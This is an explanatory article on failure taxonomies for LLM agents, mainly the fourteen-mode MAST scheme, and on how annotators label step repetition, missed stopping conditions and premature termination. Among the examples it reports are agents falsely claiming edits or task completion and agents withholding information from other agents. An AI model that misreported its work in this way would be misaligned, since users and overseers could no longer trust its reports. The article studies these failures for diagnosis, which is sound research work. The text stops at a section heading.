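# Failure taxonomies for AI agents: how annotated trajectories classify termination errors

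## What is an agent trajectory, and how is it labelled for failures?

A failure taxonomy for AI agents is a list of ways an agent can fail, each with a name and a written definition. Researchers build the list by reading complete records of agents at work, then apply it to more records to count how often each failure occurs. Some of the most common failures concern stopping: an agent quits before the work is finished, repeats work it has already done, or continues after the work is finished.

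### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a web page or run a program on its own. An agent is a language model run in a loop by other software. In each round, the software sends the model the task and the history so far, the model outputs a request for an action such as a web search, and the software carries out the action and adds the result to the history. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the fourteen-mode MAST taxonomy, describes an agent by its prompt, its conversation so far and its ability to act on an environment, for example through tools. A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that exchange messages to do one task. ChatDev, one of the systems studied in the paper, imitates a software company, with agents in the roles of chief executive, programmer, reviewer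 and tester. These agents can all run on the same model with different instructions.

The software around the model is called the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires it to have the loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters the model's context window, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. Some authors use "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble beforehand (prompts, tool definitions) and "harness" for the program that runs them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the two are not separate in practice and uses "harness" for the whole layer. An "evaluation harness" is the separate infrastructure that sets the tasks and grades the results.

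Any test of an agent tests a model and a harness together, as the AI developer Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes when execution may stop among the things a harness controls, so when a run ends too early, the model may have given up or the harness may have stopped it.

A trajectory is the full record of one run: messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Many papers say "trace" or "transcript" for the same thing. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as a sequence

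x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_T, x_T

where x_t is the state of the agent and its environment at time t, a_t is an action and o_{t+1} is the result that the agent observes. The state is only partly observable, so a log file usually holds less than the formula does. Here is an invented trajectory of ten lines, from a system with two agents, a planner and a searcher:

1. The harness gives the planner its task: save the Monday opening hours of museums A, B and C in one file.
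2. The planner asks the searcher for the hours of museum A.
3. The searcher runs a web search for museum A.
4. The search tool returns the hours, 10:00 to 18:00.
5. The searcher passes the hours to the planner.
6. The planner asks the searcher for the hours of museum A again.
7. The searcher runs the same search, gets the same result and passes it on.
8. The planner asks about museum B, and the searcher finds that it closes on Mondays.
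9. The planner writes the entries for A and B to the file.
10. The planner declares the task complete, and the harness ends the run.

The last line is false because museum C is missing. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

The number of steps in the museum run depends on how a step is defined. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) treats each thought, action and result as a separate step, and would split line 7 into several. Earlier work counted a thought, its action and its result as one iteration. Step counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define a step the same way. Real trajectories are also far longer than ten lines. The ones Cemri and colleagues used to build their taxonomy averaged more than 15,000 lines of text.

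### How a run ends

In the simplest harness, the agent ends the run by giving an answer instead of calling another tool, as in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). Other harnesses require the agent to declare explicitly that it is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, gives the agent a "report" action and never issues the report on the agent's behalf, so an agent that finishes the work but doesn't report it keeps running until it hits a limit. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests a main agent that delegates to subagents. The main agent's first "finish" call ends the run, even if results are still waiting for it.

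In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator (an agent that directs the others) or a fixed workflow may control when a run stops. ChatDev splits its work into subtasks, and two agents discuss each one until either writes an agreed marker. The *Termination* page of Microsoft's documentation for the AutoGen framework lists eleven built-in stop conditions, including a given word in a message, a response from a given agent, a message count, a token count, a time limit and a stop button outside the run.

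The page's demonstrations show how much the choice of stop condition matters, using the same agents and instructions throughout. One agent writes a haiku about Paris, and a critic is instructed to reply "APPROVE" once the writer has addressed its feedback. With a limit of three messages, including the user's request, the run stopped after the critic's first comments, before the writer could revise anything. When the developers resumed it with the same limit, the critic approved the new version and the writer then sent a thank-you message, because the message limit was the only stop condition. When they added the word "APPROVE" as a stop condition, a new run ended at the approval.

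Many runs end because they reach a set limit. *Async-RBench* allows the main agent 100 responses and each subagent 40, with an emergency cutoff at five million tokens for all agents combined. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of multilingual agents, allows 30 steps and also flags an agent as stuck after five identical actions in a row. This check is a crude automatic version of the label "step repetition", and it would miss the museum run, where the agent takes other steps between the two searches.

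A run can also end in a crash, when the model's provider returns an error or a tool fails. *RestoreBench* (2026), in which agents repair failed power-grid calculations, gives model failures and tool failures separate statuses so that they aren't confused with an exhausted budget. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found runs in which the harness supplied a final answer after the crash that no agent had written.

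How often each ending occurs varies greatly between models, even on the same tasks with the same limits. *Mind2Act World* (2026) ran three models on robot-manipulation tasks, 900 episodes each, with at most 150 decisions per episode:

| How the episode ended | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gemini-4-Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | 460 | 385 | 829 |
| Limit on decisions or simulated time | 104 | 380 | 6 |
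| The environment recorded completion | 336 | 134 | 65 |
| Settled by hand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Gemini-4-Argon ended 92% of its episodes itself and used about 33 decisions on average, against 112 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table doesn't show whether Gemini-4-Argon gives up too soon. Even an episode with the completion flag may not have a full score.

A harness can log the stop reason automatically, but someone has to judge whether the stop was premature by comparing the ending with the goal. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) made this comparison in *BABA-Bench*, which ran 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. Of the 1,053 runs that missed at least one required outcome, 744 ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Only 3% of the early finishes came from runs without a single operation,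 so the agents were not simply declining the task. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes.

### What annotators do

An annotator reads the whole trajectory and uses a list of definitions to mark each failure mode as present or absent. The annotator may be a person or a language model with the definitions in its prompt (an "LLM judge"). A trajectory can have several failure modes. In the museum run, an annotator would mark step repetition for lines 6 and 7 and premature termination for line 10, and could reasonably add incomplete verification because the planner never compared the file with the task. Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge and assigned an average of 2.9 MAST modes to each failed run.

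A present-or-absent mark doesn't record how often a failure occurs within a run, so an agent that repeats a search once gets the same mark as one that repeats it forty times. Cemri and colleagues found failure modes in successful runs too, though less often than in failed ones. Before any runs are read, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) drops those that failed through infrastructure errors. This makes sense for a study of agent behaviour, but it means that crashes cannot appear in the results.

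MAST labels the run as a whole, while other schemes label individual steps. The case for labelling steps is clearest when the run succeeds. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents software for step-level annotation, shows a multi-agent run that answers its question correctly. A scheme with one verdict per run would record it as a success and record nothing about the intermediate steps.

Step-level schemes differ in which step they want:

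- *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* asks for every step that contributed to the failure. If an agent sends the same query again after it has failed, each attempt after the first counts.
- *CodeTracer* (2026), on coding agents, asks for one step. The annotator starts at the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, asks what earlier decision led to that, and continues back until the preceding steps contain no error or the cause lies outside the run's earlier decisions. The earliest faulty decision then gets a type, such as "unproductive looping".
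- *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) asks for the agent chiefly responsible and the step where the failure originates, and has annotators note whether they feel confident or uncertain.

Tracing backward from the missing entry in the museum run would lead to line 9, where the planner wrote the file without having asked about museum C. This method would not count the repeated search in lines 6 and 7, because that search wasted effort but did not cause the third museum to be left out. A run-level checklist would still correctly mark step repetition as present.

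### Precision, recall and kappa

Two annotators will sometimes disagree, and researchers use a few standard measures to report how much. Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each make the same 100 yes/no decisions, about as many as the 98 needed to check just seven runs for fourteen failure modes. Their answers are as follows.

| | Expert: present | Expert: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: present** | 12 | 2 |
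| **Judge: absent** | 4 | 82 |

If the expert's labels are taken as correct, precision is the fraction of the judge's "present" marks that are right, 12/(12 + 2) = 0.86. Recall is the fraction of the failures the expert marked that the judge also marked, 12/(12 + 4) = 0.75. A judge that marks more failures as present tends to have higher recall and lower precision.

The two agree on 12 + 82 = 94 decisions, an agreement of 94%. That sounds better than it is. Failures are rare in this example (the expert marks 16 and the judge 14, so about 15%), and a judge that answered "absent" every time, without reading anything, would still agree with the expert on 84 decisions out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

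kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if both annotators handed out their marks at random, each at their own usual rate. By chance both say "present" with probability 0.14 × 0.16 = 0.0224, and both say "absent" with probability 0.86 × 0.84 = 0.7224. The sum gives p_e = 0.7448, and so

kappa = (0.94 − 0.7448) / (1 − 0.7448) = 0.1952 / 0.2552 ≈ 0.765

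A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that always answers "absent" would score 0. In a similar real case, Cemri and colleagues report 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 for their LLM judge.

Data sets with nearly the same percent agreement can have very different kappas. McHugh's introduction to the statistic for medical researchers, *Interrater reliability* (2012), describes one data set with 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.85, and cites a laboratory study with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.555. A widely used scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". McHugh finds that scale too generous and treats values below 0.60 as inadequate. But kappa may understate how well trained readers agree, because its correction for chance assumes that annotators guess independently, which trained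 readers mostly do not. McHugh recommends reporting both percent agreement and kappa, which seems right. Ideally, a report would also give the number of decisions behind them, since a kappa from a small sample can have a very wide margin of error.

### Share of labels and rate per run

Because one run can carry several labels, there are two ways to state how common a failure mode is. Take four runs:

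- Run 1: step repetition
- Run 2: step repetition, premature termination
- Run 3: step repetition, incorrect verification, task derailment
- Run 4: premature termination, incorrect verification

Step repetition occurs in three of the four runs, so its rate per run is 75%. The four runs have eight labels in total, and three of these are step repetition, so its share of labels is 37.5%. This share can change while the rate per run stays the same. If the developers fixed every case of incorrect verification and task derailment, five labels would remain and the share of step repetition would rise to 60%, although it would still occur in three of the four runs.

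In real data, the gap between the percentage of runs that contain a failure mode and that mode's share of all labels can be larger. Cemri and colleagues labelled 100 ChatDev runs on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found step repetition in 96 of them, but it made up only 33% of the 293 labels. The same paper reports the "prevalence" of each mode across its 1,642 trajectories, such as 15.7% for step repetition. The fourteen percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of labels, and the percentage of runs that contain step repetition must be higher than 15.7%.

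## How was the fourteen-mode MAST taxonomy built?

The MAST taxonomy started as notes on about 150 trajectories. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the trajectories, without a prepared list of failures to look for. Cemri and colleagues published the resulting list in March 2025 as MASFT and later renamed it MAST. It has fourteen failure modes in three groups. The team went on to use a language model to apply it to 1,642 trajectories.

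### The first 150 trajectories

The trajectories came from five frameworks with different purposes and structures. ChatDev and MetaGPT both imitate a software company, and MetaGPT passes the work from one role to the next. HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing software, with a central planner directing a navigator, an editor and an executor. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs one agent for each service, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a general toolkit for building agents, and in these runs its agents solved school mathematics problems.

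The researchers gave each system the kind of task it was built for and avoided artificially hard ones. For ChatDev and MetaGPT, they wrote 32 programming tasks, such as a two-player chess game for the terminal. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and their success rates were about 85% for AG2, 66% for MetaGPT, 25% for ChatDev and HyperAgent, and 13% for AppWorld.

Choosing cases for their variety in this way is called theoretical sampling. It works well for finding many kinds of failure, but the five frameworks were not a random sample, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common each kind is among multi-agent systems in general.

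### From notes to categories

Theoretical sampling belongs to grounded theory, a research method that the sociologists Glaser and Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers who use it read the data first and form their categories from what they find, instead of testing a hypothesis they already hold. With trajectories, the work goes roughly like this:

1. An annotator breaks the record into segments and gives them short labels, or codes, in the annotator's own words. This is "open coding". In the museum run, line 6 might get the code "asks for information it already has", and line 10 "declares success with a museum missing".
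2. The annotator writes memos about the codes and discusses them with the other annotators.
3. The annotator compares each new code with the existing ones ("constant comparison"). If a coding agent in another run executes a test that has already passed, the annotator must decide whether this is the same failure as line 6 or a new one.
4. Reading continues until further trajectories bring no new insights, a point called theoretical saturation.
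5. The annotators group related codes into failure modes, and the modes into broader categories.

The decisions in step 3 determine how broad each category is. For example, "step repetition" covers repeated searches, tests and requests because the annotators treated them as one failure instead of keeping three separate categories.

Saturation means only that more runs of the same kind stopped producing new codes, so a sixth framework might still have produced some. The team later added two systems and the list stayed at fourteen, which is mildly reassuring. But a language model did most of the later labelling, and it could not add new modes because it only marked the existing fourteen as present or absent.

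The annotators probably skimmed long stretches of code and tool output. Six people working 20 hours each makes 120 hours, or 48 minutes per trajectory if only one person read each. The trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines, so reading them in full would have meant covering over 300 lines a minute. The true pace may have been slower, since 20 hours is a minimum. For comparison, *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, reports that another labelled collection, by Deshpande and colleagues, took about 115 person-minutes per trajectory. One annotator took 35 minutes on average, and each of four rounds of checking took 20 minutes.

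### Revising the list

Three annotators independently labelled the same five trajectories with the first list, and their agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.24). They then discussed the trajectories until they agreed on every mode in each one, rewording definitions and splitting, merging, adding and deleting modes as they went. They tested the revised list on five new trajectories, one from each framework, so that they wouldn't be measuring agreement on trajectories they had already discussed. Agreement was much higher in this round and in a third round with another set of five.

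This procedure favours failures that people recognise consistently. A failure that is real but hard to define is more likely to be dropped during the discussions or merged into a broader category.

The method diagram in the first version of the paper still shows a draft with fifteen modes. Most of these carried over into the final list, some with new names. "Unaware of stopping conditions" became "unaware of termination conditions", and "task constraint violation" became "disobey task specification". The final list also includes "loss of conversation history", which was not in the draft.

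The final list has no separate entries for two draft modes related to repetition and wasted effort, "disruptive backtracking" and "inefficient sequential execution". An annotator using the final list could mark some backtracking as step repetition, if the agent redoes finished work, or as a conversation reset, if the discussion starts over. Inefficient sequential execution is harder to place. Judging by its name, it covers an agent that does tasks one at a time when it could have done them together. Such an agent repeats nothing and may stop at the right moment. The final list therefore covers less wasted effort than the draft did.

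The verification modes also changed. The draft separated "weak verification" from "no or incorrect verification". The final list combines missing and incomplete checks into one mode and makes incorrect checks a separate mode.

The team also used other intermediate lists. Its released human labels cover 19 trajectories, in rounds that used 18, 17, 17 and finally 14 modes. Anyone who reuses these labels has to check which list a code belongs to. For example, code 1.4 means step repetition in the fifteen-mode draft, but in the final list step repetition is 1.3 and 1.4 means loss of conversation history.

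### The fourteen modes

The final list is as follows.

| Group | Failure mode | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System design | 1.1 Disobey task specification | The system violates a requirement of the task. |
| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role. |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes completed steps. |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and falls back to an earlier state. |
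| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise that they should stop. |
| 2. Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over without good reason. |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or missing information without asking. |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task. |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and doesn't pass it on. |
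| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it. |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another. |
| 3. Task verification | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the goal or exchanged the needed information. |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The system leaves out a check, or checks only part of the result. |
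| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | The system checks the result but reaches a wrong verdict. |

Cemri and colleagues illustrate some of the modes with examples. A user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but ChatDev disobeyed the task specification by building one that takes pairs of coordinates. Another chess run shows incomplete verification, because the verifier only checked that the code compiled and never ran the program or tested it against the rules of chess.

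One exchange in an AppWorld run shows two failure modes. A supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. It then reported only that the login had failed, which is an example of information withholding. The supervisor never asked what a correct login would look like, which is an example of failing to ask for clarification. After a few more attempts, the supervisor marked the task as failed.

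The paper defines a failure as a case where the system does not achieve the task's objectives, but the failure modes also appear in successful runs.

Cemri and colleagues regard verification as the last line of defence, but argue that poor specifications, design and communication also contribute to failures. They therefore reject the objection that, since a perfect verifier would have caught every failure, all failures are verification failures. This seems right for a scheme meant to help developers, because giving every failed run the same label would not show them what to change. However, one mistake can then lead to two labels, one for the mistake and one for the check that missed it.

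### How the three groups divide the termination categories

MAST places step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions in the system design group, and premature termination in the task verification group. The group definitions partly explain the split. The first version of the paper defines the system design group (then "specification and system design") to include poor conversation management, which could cover both an agent that repeats steps and one that doesn't know when to stop. The definition of task verification includes both runs that end too early and insufficient checks on the result. This grouping treats stopping with work missing as a failure to check the result properly.

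The third group was originally called "task verification and termination", which fitted this definition. The first version uses this name in its text but shortens it to "task verification" in the diagram of the final taxonomy, and later versions keep the short form. The group covers only part of termination, so the long name is too broad and the short name leaves termination out.

As a result, no group total measures termination. The museum run adds one label to the first group, system design, for the repeated search, and one to the third, task verification, for stopping without museum C. A system with a high total for task verification may have poor checks and no early stops, and a high total for system design may come entirely from violated task requirements. Unproductive looping can also fall in the second group, inter-agent misalignment. Cemri and colleagues illustrate that group with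 a ChatDev run in which the programmer went through seven cycles of discussion with other roles and never updated its initial code for a word game.

To measure termination errors, one has to count the three modes directly instead of using the totals for their groups. One can add up their shares of labels, but adding up their rates per run would count some runs twice, since a run can repeat a step and later stop too early.

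Failures from different groups also tend to occur together. In the first version's data, the correlations between groups range from 0.43 to 0.52, with the highest between system design and task verification. Cemri and colleagues call these correlations not particularly strong and conclude that the classification is reasonable. They also suggest that one failure may cause others. The correlations are consistent with this, but they would also appear if hard tasks produced more failures of every kind.

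### What is in MAST-Data

The first version reported percentages for 151 trajectories. The collection then grew about tenfold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* presents a release with 1,242 trajectories, and the full MAST-Data has 1,642:

| System | Trajectories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 597 | 36% |
| MetaGPT | 430 | 26% |
| ChatDev | 330 | 20% |
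| Magentic-One | 195 | 12% |
| AppWorld | 30 | 2% |
| HyperAgent | 30 | 2% |
| OpenManus | 30 | 2% |

The two later additions, Magentic-One and OpenManus, are general-purpose agent systems. The tasks come from eight benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, general knowledge, and app and web use. The agents run on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama, all from 2025 or earlier.

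The growth was very uneven. The original collection had at least 30 trajectories from each of its five frameworks, which already makes 150, so it must have been nearly balanced. AppWorld and HyperAgent still have 30 each, while AG2 now has almost twenty times as many. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev make up 83% of the data, so percentages for the whole collection mostly reflect those three systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both simulate software companies, make up 46%. A failure that occurred in every AppWorld run and nowhere else would appear in fewer than 2% of the trajectories.

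People and models did different parts of the labelling:

- The experts read the original 150 or so trajectories and coded them freely, to find out what the categories should be.
- Three annotators labelled a small number of trajectories against written definitions. The first version describes 15, and the released file has 19, most of them probably labelled with lists that were not yet final.
- An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1 model, labelled the rest of the original collection. An LLM judge also produced the labels for the full data set.

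People developed the categories by reading trajectories, but a model produced nearly all of the published counts, including most of those in the first version. *MAADBench* describes the labels as o1's output, with human annotation on a subset for quality assurance. It notes that there is no separate figure for the human effort on this subset.

### What the list leaves out

Cemri and colleagues present their taxonomy as a first step and do not claim that it covers every possible failure. In the first version, they deliberately excluded some failures, such as text repetition, in which a model outputs the same text again and again. They saw it often enough to mention, but left it out because it isn't specific to multi-agent systems and can happen in a single call to a model.

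That reasoning doesn't cleanly separate text repetition, which MAST ignores, from step repetition, which it counts. Step repetition needs at least two steps, so it can't happen in a single call, but it isn't specific to multi-agent systems, since one agent working alone can run the same search twice. An annotator who sees an agent send the same message three times also has to decide whether the model is stuck on a piece of text or the agent is redoing a step.

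*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) measures how much MAST leaves out. It compares the fourteen MAST modes with its own taxonomy of 65 failure types, drawn from earlier research and from failures reported on the software platform GitHub. It found that 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from the literature belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. Every MAST mode matched at least one of the 65 types, and MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

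These figures are high partly because the GitHub failures include problems that developers meet while building, connecting and maintaining their systems. MAST only classifies how agents behave during a run, so it was unlikely to cover problems such as a faulty installation. The matching also involves a good deal of judgement. When the researchers inspected 50 of the GitHub failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 when they matched by type. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 cases, but both put well over half outside MAST.

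MAST is also limited by the kind of system the experts studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose agents act for different people and keep their information private. It notes that agents in the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace, and argues that three of the modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) depend on such a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. This is plausible for conversation reset but seems too strong for step repetition, because an agent with a private context can still forget or ignore what it has already done.

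*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a separate taxonomy for each system instead of using a fixed list. A taxonomy made this way can include failures that MAST lacks, but it makes systems harder to compare. If one system's taxonomy has a single mode for repeated steps and another's divides the same behaviour among three modes, their counts don't measure the same thing.

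## What do premature termination, step repetition and unawareness of stopping conditions mean?

MAST defines each of its three termination categories in one sentence, so annotators have to make many judgments themselves, such as whether a repeated step was unnecessary. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines similar categories, called step loop, termination miss and premature termination, as logical conditions for AgentScope, a tool that looks for failures in trajectories.

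A run has a failure if the condition for that failure is true. Each condition combines simple bookkeeping, such as counting the steps after an answer, with a "judging function", which is a yes/no question that a language model usually answers. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

### Step repetition

To mark step repetition, the annotator has to find the line where an agent finished a step and a later line where an agent repeated it, then decide whether the repeat was necessary. MAST's definition mentions delays and errors only as possible results, so an unnecessary repeat counts even if it does no harm.

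Cemri and colleagues illustrate step repetition with a HyperAgent run in which the planner and the navigator repeat the same thought. This example is less clear than a repeated search, because a thought may not complete anything. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026), a study of how one error in a run leads to others, uses a stricter working definition. The earlier step must have been completed with a result, and the annotator must name both the repeated step and that result. The HyperAgent thought would count under this definition only if it had already produced a result, such as finding the faulty file.

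AgentScope's condition is:

step loop: ∃ t : loopRepeat(A_t, B_t)

A_t = (n_{t−k}, …, n_{t−1}), B_t = (n_t, …, n_{t+k−1})

Here n_t is step t, and A_t and B_t are two neighbouring stretches of k steps each. The judging function loopRepeat tests whether the second stretch repeats the first in meaning, with no visible progress. It compares the agents' roles, purposes, actions, reasoning and tool results position by position. A program can cut the trajectory into stretches, but deciding what counts as the same meaning or as progress takes judgement.

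The museum run goes through four steps (the planner's request, the search, the result and the handover) and then immediately repeats them. With k = 4 the two stretches match, so the condition should be true. If the planner had asked about museum B in between, the two searches for museum A would not be in neighbouring stretches, and the condition would not detect the repeat. An annotator using MAST would still mark it, because MAST's definition doesn't require the repeat to follow directly.

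Bi and colleagues also describe the category as repeating prior steps "without justification". This differs slightly from repeating them without progress, since an agent can have a good reason to check something again and still learn nothing new. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems, which may query the same metric several times to see whether a service is stabilising. They found step repetition in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2, and regard it as mostly harmless in this kind of work.

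Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, judge repeated tool calls on the same benchmark more harshly. They distinguish between rerunning a failed call without correcting it and fetching the same data again to analyse it differently. The second could be useful, but they found no productive cases of it, and the vast majority of the repeats were failed calls. This may be partly because their agents worked from saved snapshots of an incident, which can't change between two identical queries the way a live service can when it recovers. An annotator therefore needs to know whether the environment could have changed before calling the second query unnecessary.

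Annotators also have to distinguish repetition from a sensible retry. *LocalLSTC* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a written rule that an equivalent retry counts as a loop only if there is explicit evidence that the previous attempt made no progress. It doesn't count if the agent brings in new information, changes a relevant condition or corrects something. For coding agents, *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) similarly treats weak progress, rather than repetition alone, as the main sign of a "duplicate step", such as reopening the same part of a file.

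It can be hard to judge whether an agent repeated a step unnecessarily. If the harness has dropped a file's text from the model's context, the agent needs to open the file again. The annotator can see from the full log that the agent once had the text, but may not be able to see that the harness later dropped it.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repetitive action when an agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments for at least three turns in a row, whether or not the repetition was needed. Any two people applying this rule should get the same count, but the count doesn't show whether the agent was stuck. In the example given, an agent enters the command "HEAD NORTH" three times, which an agent would also do if it had to walk three squares north.

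*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts pairs of state and action, so the same action in a new state is a new pair. A step counts as repeated from the third time its pair occurs. Across three sets of tasks, the researchers found repeated steps in 159 runs, of which 135 failed and 24 succeeded. Because some of these runs succeeded, they treat repetition as a signal that the agent may need help, not as a failure in itself.

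### Unawareness of termination conditions

MAST's definition refers to criteria for ending the interaction, so an annotator should be able to point to such a criterion in the task, prompts or workflow, to the line where it was met, and to activity after that line. Without a criterion, the annotator has only an impression that the run is too long. *ProcCtrlBench* notes that long runs aren't defective in themselves and that debugging a large codebase may well require one.

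The example from Cemri and colleagues is an AG2 run on a mathematics problem. An assistant agent works on the problem, and a proxy agent stands in for the user. The assistant explains that the problem doesn't contain enough data to solve it. The proxy replies "Continue", and keeps doing so when the assistant repeats the explanation.

AgentScope's condition for this kind of failure is:

termination miss: ∃ n_f ∈ N_output : |N_post| > 0 ∧ continued(n_f, N_post)

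N_output is the set of steps that give a final output, n_f is one of those steps, and N_post is the set of the assistant's steps after n_f. The condition is true if the assistant gives a final output and then takes at least one more step, and those later steps show it still reasoning or calling tools. The later steps are easy to count, and once they are found, little is left for the judging function to evaluate.

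It is harder to decide which message was the final output. In the "Continue" run, the condition is true if the explanation of the missing data counts as a final output. If only a numerical answer counts, there is no final output and the condition is false, however long the exchange goes on.

The condition also depends on whether the agent has given an answer, not on whether the task is complete. Suppose an agent gives an answer, notices a mistake and corrects it. If the first answer counts as final, this is a termination miss, even though the extra steps improved the result. An annotator using MAST could reason that the agent should not have stopped with a wrong answer, and so leave the label off.

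Annotators also disagree about how to classify agents that loop without reaching the goal. An agent that presses the same button until it hits the step limit has gone on too long, but it never finished the task. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone agents, classifies these loops as step repetition. It reports no cases of unawareness of stopping conditions, and attributes this to its agents having an explicit action for finishing or submitting.

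Classifying the loops as repetition seems right, but the explanation is weaker. An agent can have a finish action and fail to use it, and *Done, But Not Sure* was designed to detect this. Sebin and colleagues use "unawareness" more broadly, to mean "failing to stop", and mention endless looping when they describe Kimi-K2's termination problems. On this reading, a loop that never reaches the goal can get both labels, so unawareness will look more common than in the phone study even if the agents behave identically.

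A loop can count as unawareness of stopping conditions under the narrower reading too, because a stopping condition doesn't have to be success. If the prompt tells an agent to give up after three failed attempts, a fourth attempt is unawareness. Without that instruction, it is only step repetition, or perhaps a reasonable retry.

### Premature termination

MAST defines premature termination as ending a dialogue, an interaction or a whole task too early. A dialogue can end in the middle of a run, so the label doesn't always mean that the run ended early. To apply the label, an annotator needs to identify the ending and at least one thing that was still missing at that point.

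In one ChatDev case, the chief product officer ends a discussion with the chief executive before they have dealt with all the constraints on the product. This fits the definition of premature termination, but Cemri and colleagues use it as an example of disobeying a role specification, because the product officer had no authority to end the discussion. Their remedy was to let only the more senior agent end it. An annotator could reasonably mark both modes, since information was missing when the discussion ended and the product officer overstepped its role.

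In their example of premature termination, an editor agent claims to have made an edit that it hasn't made, and the run continues. The label is defensible because the editor ended its part of the work too soon, but many readers would first describe the error as a false claim.

AgentScope's condition looks only at the end of the run:

premature termination: ¬goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

H is the whole conversation history, and endReq(H) is the list of requirements for ending that AgentScope extracts from it. These can include format labels such as "Exact Answer" and "Confidence". The judging function goalMet checks whether the output of the last step, output_last, satisfies the requirements. A program can find the last step, but extracting the requirements and comparing the output with them involve judgement.

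Taken literally, the condition covers some cases that few people would call premature. If an agent does all the work but leaves out the required "Confidence" label, the final output is incomplete. If an agent gives a full answer and then adds a thank-you message, the last step does not contain the answer. That run would count as both a termination miss and a premature termination.

The condition also applies no matter who or what ended the run. Bi and colleagues describe a run in which a browsing agent kept clicking the same page and getting the same view, even after another agent had given it more precise instructions. A content filter then blocked a call to the model, and the run crashed without producing a result. It therefore meets the formal condition for premature termination, although no agent decided to stop. MAST's definition doesn't clearly exclude it either.

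*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) labels a run "premature done" only when the agent declares that it has finished, for example with the message "Done.", and an automatic check finds that the required change is missing. Runs that end without such a declaration get a different label. For research on how agents decide to stop, this rule is better than one that doesn't require a declaration, because it excludes runs that ended in a crash or at a step limit.

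Annotators who read MAST's clause about unmet objectives literally could mark premature termination in every failed run, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has also failed to meet its objective. The label is useful only if annotators restrict it to work the agent didn't do and record work it did incorrectly in some other way.

This restriction also helps to separate premature termination from missing verification, which is in the same MAST group. The two modes depend on separate questions, whether any work was missing and whether the agents checked the result:

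| | The agents checked the whole result | The agents made no check, or only a partial one |
|---|---|---|
| **No work missing** | Neither label | No or incomplete verification |
| **Work missing** | Premature termination | Both labels |

The museum run belongs in the bottom right cell. If the planner had compared its file with the task, found the file incomplete and stopped anyway, only premature termination would apply. If it had compared them and wrongly concluded that the file was complete, the annotator would add the label "incorrect verification".

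*SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agent workflows, also separates "stopping too early" from task verification errors. It defines stopping too early as ending a task before all logically required steps are done, although nothing has explicitly failed. But it lists "shallow outcome checks" among the causes, so in practice one weak check can lead to both labels. In its example, a multi-agent system produces a design and halts before starting the agents that should have implemented or validated it.

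### Impossible tasks and the "Continue" case

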